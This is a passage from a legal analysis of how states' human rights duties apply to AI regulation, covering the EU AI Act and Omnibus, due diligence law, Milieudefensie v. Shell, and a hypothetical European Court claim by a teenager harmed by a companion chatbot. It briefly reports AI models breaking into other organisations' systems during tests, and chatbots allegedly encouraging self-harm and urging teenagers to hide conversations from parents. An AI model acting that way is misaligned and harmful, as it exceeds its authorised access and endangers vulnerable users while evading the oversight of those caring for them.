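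A global treaty would have to deal with the large differences between countries that build AI and countries that import it. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, point to climate law, in which all states have responsibilities but their obligations vary with their capabilities. Courts already allow for a state's capacity when they judge its diligence, and an AI treaty modelled on climate law would include that allowance in its text.

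## How a state's duty becomes a duty on AI developers

Because human rights treaties bind only states, a legislature or a court must turn the state's duty into national law before it binds an AI company. Legislatures can regulate AI directly or require corporate human rights due diligence. Courts can read human rights into the ordinary law on negligence and other civil wrongs, and in some countries a constitutional court can rule that the legislature's protection is insufficient. A few constitutions bind companies directly, as South Africa's bill of rights does where the nature of the right allows it.

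The EU has gone furthest in legislating on AI. All 27 EU member states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, although the EU itself is not. They rely heavily on the EU's AI Act of 2024 to regulate AI companies.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act applies in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems in July 2026, days before the first of them would have applied. It also added two bans to the Act.

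| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as software that infers employees' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
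| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, including fundamental rights impact assessments | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

A ban is the simplest way to turn a state's duty into a company's. The developer must not sell the banned system, the deployer must not use it, and a company that does either risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The original list of bans covers AI that exploits a child's vulnerability to change the child's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It also covers emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

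The new ban on intimate images is more complicated because the same image generator can make holiday pictures and fake nudes. A developer breaks the ban if it markets a system intended to make such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain them from its general image generator and it has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions, such as filtering requests. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images.

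The EU legislated fairly quickly on AI tools that make sexualised fake images. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating the social network X after such images, made with its Grok tool, spread there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission had to rely on the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms. Less than a year later, the AI Act covered the tools themselves.

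The ban does not replace the criminal law that *X and Y v. the Netherlands* requires, because the AI Act does not count someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes as a deployer.

### The postponed rules on high-risk systems

Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, the developer of recruitment software will have to manage its risks, check the training data for bias and design the software so that people can oversee it. Employers that use the software will have to follow the developer's instructions and monitor how it works.

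Some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, health care, social services and housing as examples of public services.

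A health insurer, for example, would have to describe how it will use a pricing model and how often, which groups of customers the model is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them. The insurer would also have to explain how staff will oversee the model and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how customers can complain. It would then have to send the results to the market's supervisory authority, which would not have to approve them.

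The AI Act treats the use of AI in recruitment as high-risk, but Article 27 will not require ordinary private employers, such as a retailer that screens applicants with AI, to assess the effects on applicants' rights. An applicant whom the software rejects because of her ethnicity would have to rely on the developer's own checks and on discrimination law.

The rules will also exempt many older systems. They will apply to a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, this exemption covers the whole type and model. A developer that lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design to other employers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those intended for private companies have no such deadline.

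The EU gave two main reasons for the postponement: the technical standards were late, and so was the designation of national authorities to enforce the rules. Companies can reasonably ask for standards before they have to comply. The second reason is weaker because member states were supposed to designate those authorities by August 2025, and a state should not be able to use its own delay to excuse a lack of protection.

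In *La Oroya*, the Inter-American Court held Peru responsible after the government had repeatedly extended a smelter's deadlines. One postponement with published reasons is a much weaker basis for holding a state responsible, and job applicants in the EU can use discrimination and data protection law in the meantime. A second postponement would be harder to defend, since the EU has classed these systems as high-risk.

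### General-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, whom the Act calls "providers". According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

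Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the developers of these models must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
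- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

Systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights if that harm could spread widely. Article 55 of the EU AI Act therefore directly gives the companies with the most capable models part of the state's duty to protect those rights. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer has to look for that ability before a regulator asks.

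However, the Act does not specify how much risk may remain after the developer has reduced it. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, and the Act's effect depends largely on how closely the AI Office checks what they do. The Act also gives an injured person no right to compensation from the developer.

### The Commission's first enforcement cases

Developers had these duties for a year before the Commission could punish them for breaches (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

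The European Commission said its AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and plans to use formal powers where these are not enough.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 14 October that her officials had started enforcing the rules.

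On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers what happened, because the Act exempts research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, a condition that a commercial developer would have trouble meeting. The definition of a general-purpose model is a bigger obstacle to applying the Act, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

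The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument would be strongest for a model that was already on sale when the test took place and weakest for one the developer had never released.

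If the Commission's argument fails, the member states' duty to protect life would still require them to control dangerous tests in other ways, such as through computer crime law or a new safety law.

### Due diligence laws and the AI supply chain

Corporate due diligence laws apply to large companies in any industry and do not regulate AI specifically. *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston, 2025) examined more than a dozen such laws and bills and concluded that only some of them reach AI companies. It focused on harm done before anyone uses a model, for example to people who mine metals for chips. It also noted that OpenAI was criticized in 2023 over low-paid workers in Kenya who had processed violent text to train ChatGPT.

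France passed the first broad law of this kind, the duty of vigilance law, in 2017. It applies to companies based in France that employ at least 5,000 people there, or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a plan to map serious risks to human rights, health and the environment, check subsidiaries and regular suppliers, and give people a way to report problems. Anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to order a company to comply, and victims can claim damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented.

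French judges examine the content of the plans. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, partly because its risk map was too general, and the appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. A bank's plan that listed only "artificial intelligence" as a risk would probably also be too general. The bank would need to identify the systems it uses and the people they could harm.

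The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 would have extended similar duties across the EU. In February 2026 the EU cut it back severely:

| | Directive of 2024 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
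| Compensation for victims | EU-wide rules on civil liability | Left to national law |
| Companies must comply from | 2027 to 2029, depending on size | July 2029 |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are large enough to be covered by the amended directive. It would cover OpenAI and Anthropic only if they earned more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU, and many European AI start-ups are much too small. The number of employees is a poor guide to the danger an AI company poses, because a company with a few hundred staff can release a model that millions of people use.

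The directive also largely excludes what customers do with a product. It covers the operations of the company and its subsidiaries, its suppliers and, on the customer side, only businesses that distribute, transport or store products for the company. If a developer sells a model to a foreign police force that uses it to track journalists, the directive does not require the developer to examine that use. In its climate opinion, the Inter-American Court went further and said due diligence must cover the whole value chain, including customers.

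A claimant could try to avoid this limit where the developer runs the product itself. When a teenager talks to a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, the conversation is arguably part of the developer's own operations, and the directive protects the rights to life and privacy. No court has decided whether this argument works. A claimant could make a similar argument under the French law, because it covers risks from a company's own activities without mentioning its customers.

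These laws may affect developers more through the companies that buy from them. Johnston also found that due diligence laws can reach AI supply chains indirectly. A supermarket chain with 50,000 employees, for example, would have to consider whether its recruitment software discriminates, and could demand test results from the developer as a condition of the contract. This works only if the buyer has enough bargaining power, which the UN Working Group found even governments often lacked.

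The EU's cuts to its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive weaken the claim that human rights law already obliges states to make corporate human rights due diligence compulsory. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has made this claim since 2017, but the EU has now exempted most of the companies it originally meant to cover.

### Milieudefensie v. Shell and the duty of care

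A court can sometimes place a duty on a company without a new statute. Under Dutch civil law, a person or company can be liable for breaking an unwritten standard of proper conduct. Judges decide what that standard requires, and in *Milieudefensie v. Shell* they used human rights to interpret it.

In 2021 the environmental group Milieudefensie won a court order requiring Shell to cut its emissions by 45%, including emissions from customers burning its fuel. The Court of Appeal of The Hague overturned the order in 2024 but still derived a duty of care from human rights obligations on climate, as Loyens & Loeff explain. The court added that such a duty could exist even where no regulation stated it.

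Milieudefensie lost because it could not prove that Shell had to meet this particular target. Shell already planned cuts at least as deep for its own operations. For its customers' emissions, which make up most of the total, scientists agreed on the cuts the world had to achieve but not on a percentage for one oil company. The court also thought the order would do little good, since Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel, and other traders would then sell that fuel instead.

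Both problems would arise in a case against an AI developer. Suppose a patients' group asks a court to order a developer to ensure that its medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in 100,000. The judges might accept that the developer must take care but find no agreed basis for that figure. If many companies offer similar chatbots, the developer could also argue that an order against it alone would only send patients to its competitors.

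Neither argument would help a company accused of discrimination. If a court finds that recruitment software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, it can order the employer to stop using the software without having to choose a percentage. Private law is therefore better suited to a specific wrong against identifiable people than to a general risk from a whole industry.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie (2026) argued that the law provides a solid basis for a specific percentage. Shell defended the 2024 judgment and pointed out that the Supreme Court reviews only whether the lower court applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2027.

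Milieudefensie has brought a second, narrower case against Shell. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation*, it challenges investment in new oil and gas production, which Shell itself controls. It builds on the appeal court's remark that such investment may be incompatible with the duty of care. Claimants against AI developers could likewise focus on decisions the developer controls. A developer alone decides when to release its model and how much to test it first, but has little control over what thousands of customers do with it.

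Legislatures can also make private claims easier to prove. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software. A judge can order the developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. But the rules compensate only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. A person who loses a job opportunity to a biased algorithm must rely on other laws.

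### Constitutional duties to protect

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held since 1975 that the constitution obliges the state to protect people from one another. In 1993 it added that this protection must not fall below a minimum level. The court finds a breach only if the state has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of what is needed. Within these limits, parliament decides how to protect people.

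The most relevant case on dangerous technology is *Kalkar* (1978), about a new type of nuclear reactor. The court held that the legislature does not have to rule out every conceivable danger, because then almost no technology could be approved. It said that people must live with the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of practical reason. But the court expected the best possible protection against foreseeable dangers, and said that the legislature might have to reconsider its decision if new developments undermined it.

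*Kalkar* offers limited support for a constitutional duty to stop AI development over a disputed risk of extinction. It is more useful against a parliament that wrote its rules for an earlier generation of models and has not reviewed them since. As evidence accumulates that newer models can attack computer networks or help design weapons, it becomes harder to dismiss those dangers as remote.

In 2021, nine people with disabilities or serious illnesses won a case about triage, the choice of which patients to treat first when there are too few beds. They feared that doctors would put them last during the COVID-19 pandemic. The court found that parliament had failed to protect disabled people from discrimination and told it to act without delay, but let it choose the measures.

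Hospital AI software that ranks patients by their predicted chance of survival might consistently put disabled patients at the bottom. German legislators would have to protect these patients, for instance by banning certain criteria or requiring doctors to review every ranking. The hospital and the developer would have a new duty only once the legislators had acted.

That step can take years and still fail. Parliament passed triage rules in 2022 after doctors, disability groups and politicians had argued over them. Doctors challenged the rules, and in 2025 the court struck them down, finding that the federal parliament had no power to pass them. The task then fell to the country's 16 states.

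### The position in the United States

In March 1984 a father in Wisconsin beat his four-year-old son, Joshua DeShaney, causing permanent brain damage. County social workers had received repeated reports of abuse and had recorded their suspicions, but left Joshua with his father. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held 6–3 that the county had not violated the Constitution, because the Due Process Clause limits what the government may do to people and does not guarantee them protection from each other.

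Under narrow exceptions, the state must protect people it holds in custody, and many lower courts allow claims where officials created or increased the danger. Neither exception would normally help someone harmed by a commercial chatbot. A claimant also could not rely directly on the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in an American court, because the United States declared when it ratified the treaty that its main provisions do not take effect domestically without legislation.

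Congress and the states can still choose to regulate AI companies. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Under *DeShaney*, nobody can use the federal Constitution to force a legislature to pass such a law or to challenge one as too weak.

The federal government controls the most capable models mainly through a voluntary framework and export controls. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

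These measures can protect people, but they do not amount to the regulatory duty that human rights law describes. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy interests. Officials can choose whether to use them, and a rejected job applicant or an injured patient cannot invoke them. Developers can also leave a voluntary framework. Still, the United States forced a company to withdraw two models within weeks, so it could hardly claim before an international body that it has no control over its AI developers.

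### Laws without enforcement

American and international law also differ on whether a government must enforce the laws it has passed. In 1999 Jessica Gonzales repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, to enforce a court order against her estranged husband, who had taken their three daughters. The police took no effective action, and the girls were found dead in his truck the next morning. The Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that she had no constitutional right to have the police enforce the order. In 2011 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found, on the same facts, that the United States had failed to act with due diligence.

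International bodies have found that Honduras failed in its duty by not enforcing its diving rules, and Paraguay by not enforcing its pesticide rules. A government therefore cannot answer a complaint about AI just by pointing to the AI Act if it does not enforce it.

In the EU, the Commission's AI Office enforces the duties on general-purpose models, while national authorities will supervise most recruitment and credit systems. Both may lack enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The EU wrote in the Omnibus that the office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

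Due diligence does not require a regulator to pursue every breach. Talking to developers before fining them may solve a problem faster than litigation, especially when the rules are new and the developer understands the model better than the regulator. A court would probably accept that approach if officials checked what the companies told them and used their formal powers when talks failed. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence of this kind of effort, whether or not they lead to fines.

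The reply fails when officials know about a serious breach and do nothing about it. Suppose an equality body finds that a lender's AI system charges women more than men with the same finances. The AI Act lets equality bodies obtain documents through the market regulator, although companies will not have to produce most of the relevant ones until the high-risk rules apply. If the regulator receives the finding, has the power to stop the practice and takes no action for two years without a good reason, the Act would be evidence against the state.

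## Bringing a claim against a state that failed to act

An injured person can hold a government responsible for failing to regulate AI or enforce its own rules only if she can bring a complaint and prove the failure. The European Court of Human Rights' judgments on other kinds of harm show how such a case about commercial AI would probably go.

Mia, a fictional 15-year-old, lives in a Council of Europe state. Every night for months, she talks to a companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend, run by a company on another continent. When she mentions hurting herself, the chatbot continues the conversation, encourages her to keep it from her parents and never refers her to a helpline. One night she injures herself so badly that she nearly dies, and she is left with permanent disabilities.

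On 14 October 2026 eight US states made similar allegations when they sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that the chatbot coaches people to kill themselves and that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm to teenagers. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities.

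Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* quotes the state's complaint that children have become addicted to a tool that "feigns human compassion". The Florida Attorney General's Office said tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state used ChatGPT. Kentucky's suit against the company behind Character.AI is closer to Mia's case, because that service offers companion chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

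These allegations are unproven. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and in August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards on suicide and sexual chats. Fortune points out that all the allegations may concern earlier versions. But in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new safeguards did not work as intended.

### Who can complain

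Mia can apply to the European Court of Human Rights herself, even though she is a minor. The Court explains in its admissibility guide (updated February 2026) that an applicant must show that the violation directly affected her, and Mia's injuries meet this requirement. She does not have to pass the stricter test that the four individual women failed in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, because the Court said in *Cangı and Others v. Türkiye (no. 2)* (2025) that that test applies only to climate change.

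If Mia had died, her parents could have complained as indirect victims of a violation of her right to life. A complaint from a classmate who used the same app unharmed would probably fail, since the Court does not let people challenge a law or policy simply in the public interest.

Mia's complaint is against the state where she lives. A complaint against the company's home state would first have to establish jurisdiction.

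### National courts first

Under Article 35 of the European Convention on Human Rights, before applying to the European Court of Human Rights, a claimant must use the remedies in their own country that are accessible, capable of providing redress and reasonably likely to succeed. The Court's 2014 Grand Chamber judgment in *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* shows that it matters whom the claimant sues there.

Louise O'Keeffe was nine when the principal of her primary school sexually abused her in 1973. The Irish state funded the school, but the Catholic Church managed it. Ireland argued that she should have sued the bishop or the priest who acted as the school's manager. The European Court of Human Rights held that she was entitled to a remedy that could establish the state's own liability, so suits against private parties were not a substitute, however likely they were to succeed.

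Mia therefore does not have to sue the chatbot company before complaining that the state failed to regulate it. She should sue the state, for instance for negligent supervision, if national law allows this. She would need to sue the company only if her complaint was that the national courts had wrongly rejected her claim against the company, as Bărbulescu's was after he lost against his employer. A cautious lawyer would still advise her to sue both the state and the company.

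Many legal systems make it difficult to sue a regulator for doing nothing. In Ireland, O'Keeffe would have had to show that the state owed her a duty of care, and the Church's control of the school stood in the way. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that she had no effective remedy, which separately violated Article 13. If the courts in Mia's country clearly do not accept that regulators owe a duty to individual users, she can skip a hopeless lawsuit and add an Article 13 complaint. But if she skips a remedy that the Court later considers effective, it will reject her application without deciding whether the state failed her.

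An applicant must apply to the European Court of Human Rights within four months of the final national decision. The limit was six months until February 2022, according to the trade union confederation ETUC (2025). If no national remedy is available, the period normally starts when the harm occurs or when the applicant learns of it. A teenager who spends those months in hospital could easily miss the deadline unless her parents find a lawyer quickly.

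### Which right to rely on

Mia could invoke three rights. The right to life under Article 2 can apply to someone who survives if her life was in serious danger. Article 3 prohibits inhuman and degrading treatment, including by private individuals, and O'Keeffe won under it. But the Court has applied Article 3 to ill-treatment by people, and it might not count a chatbot's messages as "treatment".

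Article 8 is the safest choice because it protects private life, which includes a person's physical and psychological integrity. It would also cover a child who became severely dependent on a chatbot without any physical injury. Mia should rely on Article 8 and add Article 2, under which the Court has most fully developed the duty to regulate dangerous activities.

The government might object that nobody made Mia use the app. Ireland similarly argued that O'Keeffe had chosen her school. The Court rejected this, partly because primary education was compulsory and most families had no realistic alternative. That part of the reasoning does not help Mia, because she could have chosen not to use the app. She can still rely on the Court's statement that a state's measures must effectively protect children and other vulnerable people.

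### What the authorities knew

Nobody in government had heard of Mia before she was injured, so she cannot claim that the state breached an operational duty under the *Osman* test. She can still succeed by relying on *O'Keeffe*. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Ireland neither knew nor should have known that this teacher was a danger to this pupil. But Ireland did know that adults were abusing children, because it regularly prosecuted them. As early as 1931, the head of the police had told an official committee, using information from 800 police stations, that sexual crime was alarmingly common and that much of it was against minors.

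Mia would have to show that her government knew, or should have known, that companion chatbots could seriously harm children. She could point to a letter that 42 US attorneys general sent to AI companies in December 2025. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the officials cited suicides linked to chatbots and demanded better testing and child protection. She could also point to the later lawsuits, which received wide publicity.

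American evidence may not be enough, however. In *O'Keeffe* the Court gave no weight to an expert's comments on awareness of the risk in the United Kingdom, because it had to assess awareness in Ireland. It also disregarded what Irish society had learned since 1973. If Mia used the app in 2024, a warning from 2025 would not help her. She should look for earlier evidence from her own country, such as reports by hospitals and children's helplines or complaints to the data protection authority.

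### What the state could have done

In *O'Keeffe*, the Court held that Ireland needed, at a minimum, effective ways to detect abuse and report it to a body under state control. The Irish rules directed parents with complaints to the school's manager, usually the local priest. State inspectors checked the quality of teaching, not how teachers treated children. The abuse began in the mid-1960s and eventually came to more than 400 incidents. An inspector visited the school six times between 1969 and 1973 and received no complaint. A parent complained to the manager in 1971, but he did not tell the authorities.

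An app whose "report a problem" button sends reports only to the company has the same weakness. The state could require companies to report serious incidents involving children to a regulator, and let families complain to that regulator directly. It could also require age checks, or make companies refer users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. Having officials read children's conversations would go too far.

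The government would fairly reply that in *O'Keeffe* the Court relied heavily on Ireland having handed an essential public service to the Church while obliging parents to send their children to school, whereas a companion chatbot is a commercial product that no parent has to buy. This is a good reason to expect less of the state than in *O'Keeffe*, but it does not excuse having no safeguards, because *Öneryıldız* established that the regulatory duty covers private activities that endanger life as well as public services.

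### Would it have made a difference?

Mia cannot prove what would have happened if the state had acted, but she does not have to. In *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible if it failed to take reasonably available measures that could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm.

Four siblings in Scotland were abused by their mother's partner, W.H. In 1977 he pleaded guilty to indecently assaulting one of the girls, then aged 13, and a court put him on probation. Everyone understood he was no longer allowed to live with the family. Social workers suspected he might still be there but did not investigate properly. When the girl stopped attending school, the report for her welfare hearing did not mention the abuse.

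The Court held that the siblings did not have to prove that the abuse would have stopped "but for" the authorities' failures. It was enough that the authorities had not taken reasonably available measures that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome" or mitigating the harm. The Court found that the social services' repeated failures to investigate, share information and cooperate had significantly influenced what happened.

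This test could decide Mia's case. Suppose experts estimate that a crisis referral prevents serious injury in about three out of ten cases like hers. Under a "but for" test she would lose, because the injury would probably have happened anyway. Under *E. and Others* she could win if the Court considered three in ten a real prospect. The Court has never set a percentage. She could also win by showing that a referral might have made her injuries less severe.

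A claimant should choose carefully which missing measure to base her claim on. If she complains that the state did not require age checks, the government can answer that she would have lied about her age or switched to another app. A crisis referral for users of all ages would have been harder to avoid.

*E. and Others* relaxes only the proof that the state's failure contributed to the harm. Mia must also connect the chatbot to her injuries, and the government may blame depression or bullying instead. *Cannavacciuolo* only partly helps her, because nobody disputed that the waste around the Italian residents' homes was toxic. Stoyanova thinks *KlimaSeniorinnen* could affect other areas where harm has several causes that are hard to separate, though she left the question for another study. Mia has one advantage over the Italian residents, because a record of her conversations would show exactly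 what the chatbot wrote and when.

### When the company holds the proof

The company has that record. Mia may have deleted the app, and retyping her messages would not recreate the conversations, because a chatbot can answer differently each time and the company may have replaced the model. Even the developer may not be able to explain why the model wrote what it did. The company also controls the test results that would show whether its staff knew of the danger. Newsday reports that Florida has accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. If that happened in Mia's case, neither she nor her government would have seen the warnings.

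| What Mia must show | Who has the evidence | How a court could help |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot wrote to her | The company | Order disclosure, or enforce her right under data protection law to a copy of her data |
| That the conversations contributed to her injuries | Her doctors, and the company if it studied its users | Accept expert evidence of a general risk together with her medical history |
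| That the authorities should have known of the danger | Ministries, regulators and the company | Require the government to produce its files, and draw inferences if it refuses |
| That a safeguard had a real prospect of helping | Mostly the company | Make the government explain why the safeguard would not have worked |

Mia should use the national courts to obtain documents from the company, because the European Court of Human Rights can ask only the government for evidence. The Court can draw conclusions against a government that withholds documents without a good reason.

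The European Court of Human Rights can also shift the burden of proof to the government, depending on the facts, the allegation and the right at stake. When someone dies in police custody, for example, the government has to explain the death because only its officers know what happened. That reason may not apply to a claim about a private company's chatbot, because the government may know no more about the chatbot than the claimant does.

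Mia's best answer is that the government could have found out about the danger. By June 2026, several US states had issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to OpenAI in an investigation into users' safety (Fortune (2026)). If Mia's regulator had a similar power and did not use it, the Court could reasonably infer that an investigation would have revealed the danger. If no regulator had such a power, that would itself be a gap in the law. The American lawsuits may also help her if they make internal company documents public.

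The cost of proving what a state knew is another obstacle. O'Keeffe argued that she could not have afforded the research needed to prove what Ireland knew in 1973, research that later took a large public inquiry. The Court found her remedies ineffective for other reasons, so it did not decide whether a state must help a claimant who cannot pay for such research.

### If the state has no rules

If Mia's state had no law on companion chatbots and no regulator for them, and officials told worried parents to contact the company, her case would resemble *O'Keeffe*. Her complaint would be that the government knew of a serious risk to children and set up no protection against it, so she would not have to identify an official who made a mistake.

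The government would reply that its general laws already protected Mia, and might cite the offence of encouraging suicide, consumer law and data protection law. She would have to show why these were inadequate. The offence of encouraging suicide, for example, may require a person who intended to encourage her, and nobody at the company wrote the messages or knew about them.

She would also have to say what kind of rule was missing. The margin of appreciation lets the government choose among several forms of protection, and the government could argue that it needed time to study a new product. Causation would also be rather speculative, since the Court would have to imagine a law, assume the company obeyed it and consider whether the law would have helped her.

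### If the state does not enforce its rules

Now suppose the law requires chatbot companies to detect signs of self-harm and refer users to a helpline. Over 18 months, the regulator receives 40 complaints that this app ignores the rule. It writes to the company once, gets no answer and drops the matter.

Mia's claim is stronger here. By passing the law, the state acknowledged the risk and decided that companies could reasonably be expected to reduce it. The complaints prove that officials knew about this app. The Court would only have to consider whether enforcing the existing law would have had a real prospect of getting Mia help, not design a hypothetical one. As in *Fadeyeva*, she could use the state's own standards against it.

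The government's best defence would be that its regulator had few staff and more urgent cases. The Court accepts that authorities have to set priorities. The defence might succeed if the regulator had been investigating more dangerous apps or had already begun proceedings against this one. It would be much less convincing after 40 complaints about a danger to children and a single unanswered letter.

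A claim can sometimes be stronger against a state that passed no law than against one that failed to enforce its law. If a law was only a few months old and nobody had complained about an app, the regulator might have acted reasonably in not enforcing the law against it. A state that had known of the danger for years without passing any law would be easier to hold responsible.

### What Mia would win

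If Mia won, the European Court of Human Rights would declare that the state had violated her rights and could order it to pay compensation. The sums are often modest. In *E. and Others*, the Court awarded the three sisters €16,000 each and their brother, who had received nothing from the national compensation scheme, €32,000. Mia may need lifelong care. To recover its full cost, she would have to show a clear causal link between the violation and that expense, which is harder than showing that a safeguard had a real prospect of helping.

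The state would also have to take general measures to prevent similar violations, such as creating a regulator or giving an existing one more staff. The Committee of Ministers would supervise these measures, and campaign groups can send it their own assessments, as one did in the Council of Europe's *Rule 9.2 Communication from a NGO in O'Keeffe against Ireland* (2015).

The Court could not order the company to change the chatbot, pay Mia or even apologise. The US attorneys general are suing OpenAI directly, seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, in a settlement with nearly every US state. Mia's judgment could lead to similar safeguards only if her government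 then imposed them on the company.

### How fully states carry out judgments

States are slow to make general changes. The Committee of Ministers closed 949 cases in 2025, but 3,889 were still pending at the end of the year, not counting those against Russia (Council of Europe, *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions*, 2026).

Mia's case would probably count as a "leading" case, one that reveals a new or structural problem. The Committee closes a leading case only when the state's measures seem adequate to prevent similar violations. It closed 194 leading cases in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. Of the 1,162 still pending, 526 (about 45%) had been waiting for more than five years. If Mia's case took that long after the judgment, a new generation of teenagers would be using a very different chatbot by the time the Committee closed it.

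EU members have a similar record. The European Implementation Network's *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied* counted 650 leading judgments that EU states had not fully carried out as of 1 January 2025. These judgments had been pending for an average of five years and four months (European Implementation Network's *Rule of Law crisis*).

A government may have acted even if the case against it is still pending. Italy adopted urgent legislation after *Cannavacciuolo*, and Switzerland strengthened its climate law after *KlimaSeniorinnen*, although both cases remain open. Most states also pay compensation on time. At the end of 2025, the Council of Europe was waiting for confirmation of payment in 1,066 cases. It attributed the delays mainly to Ukraine, because of the war, and to Azerbaijan, which has stopped cooperating. Russia owes more than €3 billion, including interest.

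### UN committees and the Social Charter

Mia could take her complaint to a UN committee instead. The Committee on the Rights of the Child may suit her best, because it has already called on states, in General Comment 25, to regulate digital products for children. The Human Rights Committee could consider her rights to life and privacy, and the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights her right to health. Each can hear her only if her state has accepted its complaints procedure. The United Kingdom, for example, has accepted none of the three.

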